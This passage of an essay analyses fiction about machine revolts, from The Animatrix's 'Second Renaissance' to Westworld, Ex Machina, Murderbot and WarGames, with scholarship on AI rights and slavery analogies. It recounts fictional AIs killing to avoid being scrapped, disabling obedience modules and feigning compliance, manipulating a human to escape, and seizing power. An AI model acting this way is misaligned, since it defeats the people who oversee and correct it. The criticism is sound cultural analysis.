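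Human nations respond with a blockade, and Zero One sends ambassadors to the United Nations to present plans for a stable, civil relationship with humanity and ask for admission. The United Nations refuses, and its guards seize the ambassadors. Summaries disagree about the order of events. The Matrix 101 puts the sanctions and blockade before the appeal, while Cyberpunk Matrix's *The Second Renaissance* puts the refusal first. The machines were asking for relief from pressure if the blockade came first, but otherwise the blockade was the humans' answer to a peaceful request. In both versions, humans turn down talks with an opponent that has not attacked them. The film doesn't show the proposed terms, so viewers can't tell whether they were fair.

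Part II begins with a nuclear bombardment of Zero One. The machines survive because, according to the narrator, they have little to fear from heat and radiation. Person calls this absurd, since no metal withstands the temperature at the centre of a nuclear explosion. The machines then advance in every direction, and human territories surrender one after another. This is the first time the machines as a group use force. They could have stopped at their own border or offered terms to the countries that had surrendered, but the film shows them doing neither. Stopping at the border, however, would have left them poorly protected against enemies who still had nuclear weapons.

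Human leaders then decide to block out the sun, the machines' main source of energy, in a plan called Operation Dark Storm. In *The Matrix*, Morpheus does not know who struck first. Here it is humans, who darken the sky later because they are losing. Person describes planes laying black smoke and argues that rain would clear it within days. Collar, in *The Animatrix*, instead describes a cloud of nanomachines, which might stay up longer. Either way, the plan threatens every plant on Earth, and therefore the people it is supposed to save. The leaders could instead have negotiated while humanity still had some territory to bargain with.

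The machines keep fighting. They replace their humanoid bodies with ones that look like insects and squid, experiment on captured soldiers, and discover that they can draw energy from human bodies. When the remaining leaders surrender at the United Nations, the machines' representative tells them, "Hand over your flesh and a new world awaits you." It signs the surrender and then sets off a nuclear bomb inside its body, killing the leaders. The machines put the surviving humans in pods, connected to the simulation known as the Matrix.

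The Matrix 101 and Cyberpunk Matrix, which both go through the plot step by step, describe only experiments on prisoners. Some online summaries claim that human supporters of Zero One first volunteered as a power source, and that the machines accepted this as a sign of friendship. That version would also fit badly with the representative's speech, which ends "We demand it." The difference matters because volunteers would mean the pods began with consent. Without them, the system begins with captives, when the machines are winning and have more choices than ever before.

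### Borrowed history

The film supports its case for the machines with images and phrases from real atrocities. MetaFilter's *Thus did Man become the Architect of his own demise* (2011), a discussion thread about the shorts, points out that the film's defence lawyer quotes from *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. In that 1857 case, the United States Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, so Dred Scott, an enslaved man, could not sue for his freedom in federal court. The lawyer quotes the ruling as a warning, because a court had once applied similar reasoning to human beings.

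TV Tropes' *The Animatrix* lists Tiananmen Square and the mass burials of the Holocaust among the events that Part I evokes. Person recognised the 1968 photograph of a South Vietnamese police chief shooting a Viet Cong prisoner in the head, with a robot as the victim. Another TV Tropes page adds the biblical Exodus and the slave ship *Amistad*. Captive Africans took over the *Amistad* in 1839 and killed its captain, and in 1841 the Supreme Court freed them because they had never lawfully been anyone's property. B1-66ER's trial also depends on whether the robot is property, and it loses.

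The name B1-66ER, which appears in both the film and the comic, spells "Bigger" if the digits are read as letters. Matrix Wiki traces it to Bigger Thomas, the main character of Richard Wright's novel *Native Son* (1940). Bigger, a poor young Black man in Chicago, accidentally kills his white employer's daughter and later deliberately murders his girlfriend. His lawyer tells the court that a lifetime of oppression helped to produce the first killing, but the judge sentences him to death. A viewer who knows the novel might therefore see B1-66ER as both wronged and guilty, though the film's narrator never quite says so.

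The restaged photographs appear in the shorts, but the full names, the case title (*The State of New York v. B1-66ER*) and the longer testimony come from the comic. People who watch only the shorts get less of the legal argument and far more of the violence.

The images work by directing viewers' existing sympathy for human victims toward the machines. In *Programmed Pain*, a dissertation on robot fiction, Sexton (2025) argues that writers use robots' bodies to carry unresolved human traumas. She starts by asking why stories about robots are so full of violence against them when readers generally assume that robots feel no pain. "The Second Renaissance" fits her description well, but not every viewer feels that sympathy for the machines. Person thought that the attack on the android might have disturbed him if it hadn't kept reminding him of a robot prostitute in the cartoon comedy *Futurama*.

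The comparisons also get less consistent as the story goes on. Person notes that Zero One's exports recall Japan's sales to America after the Second World War, while its founding recalls Israel's, so in the film the persecutors eagerly buy goods from the survivors. In Part II the surrender document borrows from the one Japan signed in 1945, which puts the humans in Japan's place and the machines in the Allies'. The narrator calls the humans' destruction of the sky a "final solution", the Nazis' term for the murder of the Jews, but the machines later experiment on prisoners, as Nazi doctors did.

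### Who is telling the story?

Both shorts take the form of a historical record. A voice welcomes the viewer to the archive of Zion, the last free human city, and opens historical file 12-1. A serene female figure, the Instructor, then narrates. (Julia Fletcher voices her in English, according to Anime News Network's *Second Renaissance (OAV)*.) Some summaries say that the story comes from the machines' archives, but the opening words contradict them, and Tobey, in *The Animatrix*, also places the file in Zion. Cyberpunk Matrix describes the Instructor as an artificial intelligence that interprets the archive. She could be artificial and still belong to the humans, so that description doesn't settle who wrote her account.

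Matrix Resolutions argues that machines wrote The Second Renaissance and planted it in Zion to convince humans that they had caused their own enslavement. The best evidence is the narrator's vocabulary. She calls humans strange, multiplying "mammals", which is an odd way for people to refer to themselves. The site transcribes the phrase as "loosely multiplying" and bases a theory about machine attitudes to reproduction on the word "loosely", but other transcriptions have "endlessly". It also questions how humans could promise that B1-66ER's name "will never be forgotten", since the later films reveal that the machines regularly destroy Zion and let it start again. Finally, it doubts that humans would call their own defeat a renaissance, but Person takes the title as a grim reference to humanity's new servitude, which a human archivist could also have intended.

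The narrator also asks for mercy on "man and machine for their sins", and the file includes the machines' experiments on prisoners. A propagandist for the machines would have had good reason to leave out the experiments, unless the aim was to frighten people. Matrix Resolutions cites a later online game in which Zion's archives show signs of tampering, but other writers could have added that idea.

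Morpheus doesn't know who started the war, yet his own people's archive contains a file showing who did. Perhaps he had never seen the file, or someone planted it later. Or the Wachowskis may not yet have worked out the history in 1999.

A viewer can distrust the narrator and still believe parts of the story. The killing, the riots and the bombing appear as news or surveillance footage, although whoever compiled the file also chose the footage. The most doubtful claims are the ones we have only her word for, such as that the early machines were "loyal and pure" and that Zero One offered a civil relationship. These are also the claims that do most to make the war look unnecessary.

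### Persuading a machine in "Matriculated"

In "Matriculated", another short in *The Animatrix*, Peter Chung shows humans trying to win a machine over long after the war. A small group of rebels lure machines to a laboratory on the Earth's surface, knock them out and connect them to a simulation the rebels designed to teach them compassion. The rebels hope that a machine will then choose to help Zion.

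A rebel called Alexa lures two machines to the laboratory. One of the rebels' robots destroys the first, and Alexa stuns the second with electricity. Inside the simulation, this machine feels fear and wonder, and seems to become attached to her. When other machines attack, Alexa disconnects the captive and it defends her, but she is fatally injured and the other rebels die. The machine connects her and itself to the simulation. When she realises she is trapped there with it, she screams and dissolves. The machine then goes outside alone to look at the sea, as she did at the start.

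The experiment partly works. The machine changes sides and risks itself for a human, though in "The Second Renaissance" nobody gives the machines any reason to do this after their exile to Zero One. But the rebels kidnap the machine and control everything it sees, as the machines do to humans in *The Matrix*, and it is doubtful whether a change of loyalty brought about this way is the machine's own choice. The machine learns attachment from the rebels, but it doesn't learn to ask for consent, because they never asked for its own. It then takes Alexa into the simulation without asking, as she did to it.

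Matrix Resolutions is more hopeful and argues that machines in these films make choices as people do and can befriend their enemies. Reviewers were harsher on "Matriculated". Sketches of Time ranks it last in the anthology and calls the long simulation sequence mostly pointless spectacle. Person ridicules the rebels for keeping a secret laboratory brightly lit on the surface, where any passing machine could find it. The rebels die because of this poor security, so the ending doesn't show that befriending machines was a mistake.

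### Testing the argument

TV Tropes concludes from "The Second Renaissance" that humans could have avoided the disaster by treating the machines better. The plot partly supports this. Apart from B1-66ER, the machines respond to mistreatment by protesting, emigrating, trading and asking for talks, and they go to war only after a nuclear attack. "Revolt" is an odd word for this, because by the time the war starts the machines have already left and are not trying to overthrow anyone.

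The moral case for the machines depends on their being sentient, which the film assumes. Person objects that it skips the moment when machines became sentient, perhaps the most important event in the history it tells. The narrator says that the machine was "endowed with the very spirit of man" and might have deserved "a fair hearing". The second phrase is more modest, since people could give a machine a hearing before they had decided whether it felt anything, and the hearing might help them find out. The android's cry of "I'm real" moves the audience, but a machine with no feelings could produce the same words.

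As for the prudential case, Matrix Resolutions gives B1-66ER a motive that almost any machine with a goal would share: it can't serve Krause once he has scrapped it. This motive requires no fear of death, but it doesn't easily explain why B1-66ER would kill the master it wants to serve. If this explanation is right, better design might have prevented the first killing as surely as better treatment. Asimov's Three Laws, for example, would have required B1-66ER to let Krause destroy it. The film never shows a robot that is content to be replaced, so it can't show that rights were the only way to keep the peace. Such a robot would make more pressing the separate moral question of whether anyone should build a mind that accepts its own destruction.

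The film also treats the machines as one people. In Part I, the humans make this mistake when they condemn millions of robots for what one robot did. After the exile, the film seems to make the same assumption. Zero One has one policy and one voice at the United Nations, and no machine objects when its side experiments on prisoners or blows up leaders who have surrendered. People who propose rights for machines usually expect them to have individual interests, and individuals with different interests would probably disagree about a war. The machine in "Matriculated" changes its mind, so at least one story in the anthology allows for machines that disagree.

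Recognition might not have solved the economic problem either. If the court had acquitted B1-66ER and governments had granted robots wages and property, the robots would still have worked faster and longer than people, and many humans would have lost their incomes to neighbours instead of to a foreign state. Legal scholars have since used game theory to argue that AI rights could make peaceful trade more attractive than conflict. In the film, the two sides already trade heavily, and the humans attack partly because nearly all the gains go to the machines. To prevent the war, the two sides would have needed a way to share those gains, which rights for machines don't automatically provide.

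The machines' cruelty in Part II makes it hard to see them only as victims. The Matrix 101's reviewer sympathised with them throughout Part I, then found their experiments deeply disturbing. One MetaFilter commenter said sympathy turned to horror between three and a half and four and a half minutes into Part II. Another still thought the humans had done at least as much wrong. A few enthusiasts' reactions can't show how most viewers reacted, but they do show that people who noticed the machines' cruelty could still blame the humans for the war.

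One defence of the machines is that they had no choice. A passage in *Philosophers Explore The Matrix*, a 2005 collection edited by Christopher Grau, argues that they farm humans as a direct result of humans' attempt to exterminate them, and that they do so as painlessly as possible. It compares them favourably with people who run factory farms. The pods in *The Matrix* may be painless, but the prisoners in Part II are plainly in agony. The claim of necessity also depends on bad physics. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat and needs at least that much energy from food, so a human power station would consume more energy than it produced. Viewers can accept the premise for the sake of the story, but they are then accepting a necessity that the writers invented.

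Even if the machines needed the energy, they did not need to kill leaders who had just signed a surrender. A reader of Matrix Resolutions suggests that the bomb was a very quick execution for war crimes, since those leaders had launched the nuclear attack and darkened the sky. But the film mentions no trial for them, although B1-66ER had received one. An earlier attack can justify fighting back, but it does not justify everything the victim does after winning.

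Someone who opposes AI rights could also point to the narrator's opening lines. She says that man made the machine in his own likeness, and that "thus did man become the architect of his own demise". She blames the creation of the machines before she mentions any mistreatment of them. On this view, the first mistake was to build servants with human wants, and if people hadn't built them, the question of B1-66ER's rights would never have come up.

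## Stories told from the machines' side, and objections to them, 2004–2026

After "The Second Renaissance", several expensive series, films and games made mistreated machines their main characters. Some ran for years, so their writers could also show what the machines did once they were free, and the machines were often no kinder than the humans had been.

Stories about machines that take over for a purpose also continued. In *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, decides that people can't look after themselves because they wage too many wars and do too much damage to the planet. It orders the company's household robots to confine people to their homes. Susan Calvin welcomed a similar takeover in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", but in the film she helps to destroy VIKI. Another robot, Sonny, who was built to be able to disobey the Three Laws, has a grievance because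 the company plans to destroy him. He still sides with the humans because VIKI's plan seems heartless to him. Viewers will probably like Sonny and fear VIKI, but treating Sonny better would not have changed VIKI's conclusion.

### Machines with a grievance

The Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–09) are robots that humans built to make life easier. They rebelled, fought a war and vanished for forty years after an armistice. When they return, some look exactly like people, and they kill billions in a nuclear attack. Nobody has owned a Cylon for decades by then, so past servitude can't justify the attack, though it may explain it. About fifty thousand humans escape in a fleet of spaceships. The series starts firmly on the side of these refugees, but later episodes show humans torturing and raping Cylon prisoners. A Cylon called Sharon also joins the fleet and becomes one of its most sympathetic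 officers.

The human-looking Cylons also have servants, metal soldiers called Centurions, which they keep obedient with devices that limit their intelligence. In the fourth season, one faction of Cylons removes the devices during a quarrel with another, and the Centurions immediately shoot the other faction. In the finale, the humans give the surviving Centurions a ship and let them go, knowing that they might come back. They apparently haven't returned by the epilogue, which is set 150,000 years later.

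*Westworld* (2016–22) has a similar reversal. Rich visitors pay to enter a theme park where they may befriend, rape or shoot robot "hosts". The hosts can't leave, and technicians repair them and erase their memories, so they forget the abuse. After one of the park's founders, Robert Ford, gives them access to old memories, a host called Dolores shoots him at a party and opens fire on the guests. Viewers discover the abuse alongside the hosts, so most of the sympathy in the first season goes to the hosts. But Ford planned his own death, and somebody scripted the escape of another host, Maeve, so it is hard to say how much of the revolt is the hosts' own doing.

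Dolores then rewrites the personality of Teddy, a host who loves her, because he is too gentle for her war. He kills himself. By the fourth season, a host rules a city where humans follow scripts to entertain other hosts. Anyone who objected to the park because it controlled the hosts' minds has the same reason to object to the city.

The captivity in *Ex Machina* (2014) is more intimate. Nathan, who owns a huge internet company, keeps a robot called Ava in locked rooms and brings in a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Caleb learns that Nathan will wipe Ava's memory when he builds the next model, and finds footage of an earlier robot smashing her own arms to pieces against a door. He arranges Ava's escape. Ava and a silent servant robot, Kyoko, stab Nathan. Ava then walks out and leaves Caleb locked inside, presumably to die.

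Most of *Ex Machina* follows Caleb, so viewers tend to share his pity for Ava and then his shock. Ava has a plausible defence for killing Nathan, who was holding her prisoner and planned to erase her. Leaving Caleb locked in is harder to defend because he had helped her, although he was also the only person left who knew what she was. Nathan says the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. If Nathan also gave her the wish to escape, she may have been pursuing an assigned goal without feeling anything about either man. The film works as a story of revolt against mistreatment, and nearly as well as one of a very small-scale takeover in pursuit of a goal.

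In the video game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), the player decides how androids respond to being treated as property. The game is set in Detroit in 2038, where androids ride in a compartment at the back of the bus. One playable android, Markus, leads an uprising, and the player chooses between peaceful protest and armed attack. The game keeps a score of public opinion, and if it is high enough, a peaceful protest can end with the president calling off the army. If it is low, soldiers may kill the protesters. Violence can also succeed. The androids must survive for their stories to continue, so the player has a reason to sympathize with them from the start. But the game isn't evidence that protest would work for real machines, because its writers decided how much the president cares about public opinion.

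Kara, another playable android in the game, runs away with a girl called Alice to protect her from a violent father. Late in the game, players learn that Alice is an android too, and have to decide whether that changes anything after they have spent hours keeping her alive.

The machines in *The Creator* (2023) are the most innocent. After a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles, the United States bans AI and attacks the robots of New Asia, where they live peacefully among humans. The army sends a former soldier, Joshua, to find the machines' new weapon, which is a robot child. A robot later tells him that human error caused the explosion and that the Americans blamed AI. Nearly all the film's sympathy is with the machines, who want people to leave them alone. The story is close to the first half of "The Second Renaissance" without the prisoners and the pods. The machines' innocence also makes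 the political problem easy, since few people would want a war against machines they knew were harmless, whereas a real government would not know whether they were.

In *Murderbot* (2025), a television series based on Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017), a company rents out a security robot made partly of cloned human tissue. A device called a governor module forces it to obey. The robot disables the device and privately names itself Murderbot. It could now kill its clients, but it would rather watch soap operas. It pretends to obey because the company would destroy it after finding out that the module was disabled. When the scientists it is guarding discover the truth, some of them are frightened, but it goes on protecting them. The company takes it back and wipes its memory. The scientists restore the memory and offer the robot a home, but it leaves to work out for itself what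 it wants.

Murderbot narrates the series, and its sarcasm provides most of the humour and earns it most of the audience's sympathy. It has all the motives for revolt that the Cylons and the hosts have, but no interest in revolting. The scientists can't hear the narration, so they can judge Murderbot only by its behaviour, and it had behaved like an obedient machine even while it was free to do as it liked.

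### Counting machines in fiction

Seven well-known titles can't show how fictional machines usually behave. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with seven members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, to pick 115 fictional AI systems that first appeared between 1912 and 2019. They wanted a variety of periods and media, works with social impact, and unusual kinds of AI. Where several systems were alike, they kept the original. Of the 115, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, and nearly all came from Japan or the United States.

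The researchers scored each system on traits such as friendliness to humans, consciousness, language, learning and human shape, in five steps that appear to run from 0 to 1. Two experts' scores agreed well (a kappa of .86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then used a clustering method that starts with every system on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They stopped at four:

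| Group | Systems | Mean friendliness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy, several of Asimov's robots |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, talking vehicles |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | automatic devices with little intelligence |

The average friendliness, weighted by group size, is about 0.73, which suggests that most fictional AI is fairly friendly towards people. The human-like group, which includes most of the artificial servants, scored highest, but the differences in friendliness between groups were not statistically significant. Skynet's group averages 0.82, so the groups don't separate killers from helpers. That average could come from 25 mildly friendly systems, or from about 20 devoted ones and a few murderous ones. Osawa and colleagues don't report how many of the 115 were hostile.

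Their selection rules would make such a count hard to use anyway, because they kept originals and left out imitations. Fifty films that copied Skynet would add nothing to the sample. That is sensible for mapping the range of ideas in science fiction, but it doesn't show how often audiences see each idea, since they watch the imitations too.

*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analysed 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian. This shows which robots scientists like to cite, and someone trying to build a household helper has an obvious reason to mention a friendly one.

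### Robot revolts and slave revolts

Most stories about machines with a grievance draw on the history of slavery. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, examines this connection in *Enslaved Minds* (2020). She begins with the old dream of a life of ease, which in practice people achieved by making an exploited underclass do the work. In her view, the question of wronging a machine arises when people give it mental faculties, not just muscle power. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

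Besides *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner*, Dihal discusses Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, in which the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city and robots do the heavy work. Socrates asks the robots whether they can think, and one answers by planting bulbs that spell out words when they come up. The citizens then have to decide what they owe the robots, a question raised here without anyone dying.

In *The Robot Uprising*, a podcast episode, Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, tells Molinsky that robot stories share the plot of the American slave narrative. The robot comes into the world, suffers in a household, becomes aware of its position, wants freedom, and plans to escape or to destroy its master. In the film of *Bicentennial Man*, the father says the robot, Andrew, is property and then tells his family to treat him as a person. Hampton compares this to slaveholding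 households, which denied that slaves were human while depending on their humanity. The comparison also fits *Westworld*, where guests pay to hurt the hosts because the hosts react like people.

One objection is that the comparison trivialises slavery. Slave owners had overwhelming evidence that the people they enslaved were human, while it is an open question whether a machine has a mind. Comparing the two can suggest that the humanity of slaves was once an open question as well. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, describes how supporters present AI rights as the next step in a long expansion of rights. It cites the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who felt that rejecting personhood for AI was akin to what American slave owners had said about slaves. That feeling may make someone reluctant to deny AI personhood, but it doesn't show that a machine has any interests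 to protect.

Molinsky puts a version of this to Hampton, pointing out that robots literally are not human. Hampton answers that defenders of slavery used the same argument. They did, but their claim about slaves was false, while a machine such as a vacuum cleaner really is not human. His better answer is that people who treat a robot like a slave will suffer some of the same side effects as slave owners did, even if the robot has no consciousness. This claim about human psychology could be tested without settling whether machines feel anything, but he gives no measurements.

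Critics also object that the slaves in these stories are usually white. Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that Western culture mostly portrays intelligent machines as white, partly because it associates intelligence and power with whiteness. In *Blade Runner*, for example, white actors play the leading replicants, who are runaway slaves, while the people whose history the film borrows are almost absent. Yet according to Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*, people have always understood robots mainly through race, sex, labour and immigration.

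*Ex Machina* is a poor example of machines being exclusively white, because it has about as many non-white robots as white ones, counting those in old footage and in Nathan's cupboards. But it does rank them by race. Ava looks white and escapes, while Kyoko looks Asian, never speaks and dies during the escape, and a Black robot appears only in the footage. Nathan designed the robots, though, and the film-makers may have intended the ranking as a comment on him. *The Creator* has a Black hero and many Asian robots, which avoids the image of a white robot slave but puts Asian people and machines on the same side of a war.

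Black artists have also used the robot revolt. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) opens with "Clear", a 1983 track by Cybotron, a Black duo from Detroit. In the song, machines take over and erase everything human, and Mudede describes it as a celebration.

### Bryson's case for owning robots

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, would say that the humans in these stories went wrong when they built the machines. In the 1990s she worked on a nonfunctioning humanoid robot with only a torso and a head. When passers-by told her that it would be unethical to unplug it, she told them that it wasn't plugged in.

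In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that robots should be "servants you own". She thinks people have limited time for social relationships and shouldn't spend much of it on objects. She also worries that if an army or a company can say the robot made the decision, the people who built and deployed it may escape responsibility. She compares this to the Abu Ghraib prison, where blaming a few privates as "bad apples" drew attention away from the chain of command.

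Bryson says robot builders have a strict duty to make only robots that their owners owe nothing. They should mass-produce the bodies, back up the memories continuously and avoid a human shape where they can. Nobody should hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. She argues that a robot can fail to reach a goal, but will find this distressing only if somebody designs it to.

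In her blog post *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) says that the robots of *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* are modified clones, and that owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. Murderbot, with its cloned tissue, would probably count as well. By 2015 she had stopped using her line about robots as slaves in talks, because she had realised that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. She and the makers of these films largely agree about the characters on the screen, but disagree about whether anyone needs to build robots like them.

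Her argument depends on builders being able to tell which designs would produce something that can suffer. If they can't, a company could follow her rule in good faith and still build a machine that can suffer. Bryson discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to err on the side of caution, because mistreating a sentient being would be so serious. She replies that caution also does harm, by wasting attention and misplacing blame. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the machine is to be sentient, and her position looks much stronger for a dishwasher than for Ava.

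Another way to avoid a revolt would be to build servants that have minds and enjoy serving. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends this even for machines as intelligent as people. He considers the objection that this would also make it permissible to engineer humans who are eager to serve. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that making willing AI servants impairs their autonomy. Recent fiction has given the contented servant less attention than the rebel, but the figure is old and has an ugly history. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* traces the devoted robot nursemaid of Asimov's "Robbie" (1940) to the stereotype of the loyal Black "Mammy", which *Gone With the Wind* had just made popular again.

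### Metaphors and forecasts

The political scientist Isabella Hermann doubts that any of these stories are really about AI. In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, she reads the humanoid robot as a stand-in for people whom society excludes. To her, *Ex Machina* is about a woman's emancipation, and *Battlestar Galactica* is about a society in which anyone might be the enemy. To tell such stories, writers have to make AI almost magical. She thinks people who then take the films as forecasts worry about the wrong things and overlook problems such as police software that learns from biased records and sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

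Hermann (2024) argues in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* that Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* represent a fear of any system that nobody can oppose. Her best example is the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, which replaced the human world government of Aldous Huxley's novel, already oppressive, with an AI called Indra. She suspects that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would likewise replace the court with an AI.

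The metaphorical reading is persuasive about why the stories move people, but a story can be a metaphor and still describe something that could happen. HAL may represent bureaucracy, but a real machine given conflicting instructions may also behave badly. In 2018 Hermann could describe real AI as a technical tool for jobs such as translation, logistics and detecting cancer. AI systems have since become much more general, so that description no longer supports the claim that fiction misleads.

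Heffernan makes a stronger accusation in *Orga is not Mecha*. She traces the AI industry's warnings about superintelligent machines to fiction, and regards the fear as the industry's unconscious way of avoiding responsibility for the environmental and social damage it does. Even if she is right about the motive, the warnings could be true, and refuting them would require showing what is wrong with the reasoning behind them.

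The critic Jo Lindsay Walton (not Jo Walton, who wrote the Thessaly novels) objects to sympathy for the machines. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), Walton imagines a country where massacres happen every day and storytellers ask the public to feel for the murderers' weapons. In the stories, the weapons suffer persecution and struggle for recognition, much as the real victims do. This is an analogy for science fiction about AI, an industry that Walton says worsens inequality and climate change. Many of the industry's harms, such as surveillance or the loss of skills when companies outsource work to software, have no equivalent in human behaviour. It is therefore hard for a story about an uprising to show them, or to show that they fall hardest on people who are already badly off.

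An obedient machine can do all of this damage. Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, a review of the book in which Dihal's chapter appeared, reports the historian E. R. Truitt's finding that artificial servants in medieval literature spied and policed boundaries for the powerful. Many people in those stories had reason to fear the servants' owners, even though there was no threat of revolt.

Walton also criticises the effect of letting a machine tell its own story. Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) includes a scientist who wants to open the "black box" of a robot's mind. But Klara, the robot, narrates the book and explains herself very well, whereas real machine-learning systems are hard to interpret because the patterns they learn don't translate easily into rules people can follow. The same is true of Murderbot. An audience that can hear a machine's inner voice no longer has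 to wonder whether the machine is conscious.

Whatever the writers intend, some of the audience will take the machines literally. Bryson says that many people who make and enjoy science fiction think they are examining the future. In her experience, a large proportion of its fans are comfortable concluding that people have moral obligations to anything that perceives, communicates and remembers. Some were proud of this conclusion and angry when she disagreed.

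## Films in policy debates, from WarGames to the killer-robot campaign

President Ronald Reagan took *WarGames*, a film about a dangerous computer, literally. He watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, and fifteen months later he signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security. This is the best-known case in which a film about a machine is said to have changed government policy, and the claim can be checked against names and dates.

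### Reagan and WarGames

In *WarGames*, a teenager, David Lightman, searches for computer games by having his computer dial one telephone number after another. He gets into a machine at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The military has put this machine in charge of launching missiles because too many officers failed to turn their keys in a drill. It keeps playing after Lightman wants to stop, and nearly launches real missiles to win. It has no grievance against anyone, and stops when it works out that nobody can win. The film warns about both who can break into a military computer and what the military lets a computer control.

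Reagan saw *WarGames* so early partly by luck. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two screenwriters, says in MEL Magazine's *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway and signalled that he would call her. He called her office the next day and arranged the screening.

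The rest of the story comes mainly from *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. On the Wednesday after the screening, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen the film and, since nobody had, described the plot in detail. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. A week later, Vessey told the president that the problem was much worse than he thought. After a series of memos, studies and working groups, Reagan signed NSDD-145 on 17 September 1984.

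Latham drafted the directive and put the NSA in charge of securing computers. In Kaplan's view, Latham's wording would have given the agency oversight of every computer in America, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected, and Congress passed a law that denied the NSA this power. Even if the film started the process, its plot had little to do with the NSA's authority, which was the most disputed part of the directive.

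Kaplan's account of the meetings has fairly good support. In Cybersecurity Caucus' *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), a repost of his New York Times article, he says he relied on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The War Zone's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* links the date of the screening to the library's list of films the Reagans watched. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. He also confirms that the president later mentioned the film to members of Congress.

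It is harder to show that the directive would not have existed without the film. Latham answered quickly, so he presumably already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist, had warned the Pentagon about intrusions for years without much success. He also advised the screenwriters, and told them that NORAD's supposedly isolated computers were reachable because staff left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, points out that Ware's warning finally got through to the Pentagon through a Hollywood film and the president. The film probably got the problem attention sooner, but officials who knew how bad it was might have written a similar directive a few years later anyway.

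David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for Lightman, credits the film with much more. He told MEL Magazine that after *WarGames* the Americans and the Russians took weapons systems offline and put more humans in control of them, but he offers no evidence. Weinberg says films did not shape Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his opinions on both long before. He does think *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, which is a weaker but believable claim.

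According to Bankston, congressional committees considering the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from WarGames in 1984, and someone described the film as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on hacking. The clips are a fairly clear example of framing, since they presented hacking as a possible cause of nuclear war when most teenage hackers had much more mundane aims.

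Nearly all of this policy concerned hacking, as the teenager does in the film, rather than machines taking control. By the time Reagan's question reached Latham, it was about whether someone could hack into the military's most sensitive computers. The film also warned against handing military decisions to machines, and at least one senior officer agreed. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the screenwriters that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop so that the military could respond faster, and that he slept well because he was still in charge. In Kaplan's story, nobody asks Vessey to look into that danger. *WarGames* is therefore good evidence that a film can draw a powerful person's attention to a technical risk, but it is weak evidence on whether stories of machines taking over affect policy on machines.

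*WarGames* is also only one case, and people remember it because a policy followed. Kaplan begins his article by saying that films rarely influence public policy, as quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016). David Kirby, who studies scientists who advise film-makers, calls attempts to repeat the film's influence "the WarGames effect". Scientists who worked on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) hoped to stop people laughing at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth. Kirby compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future, because they show people a frightening future that they can still prevent. A list of successes can't show how often this works, though, because people rarely document the films that officials watched and forgot.

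### The campaign to ban killer robots

In 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, and the next spring a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It wanted a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. A drone that bombs a wedding because it mistakes the guests for soldiers has not rebelled against its orders, and the objection that no machine should decide whom to kill applies even to a drone that never makes a mistake. But the phrase "killer robots" reminds people of *The Terminator*, and critics thought the campaigners had chosen it for that reason.

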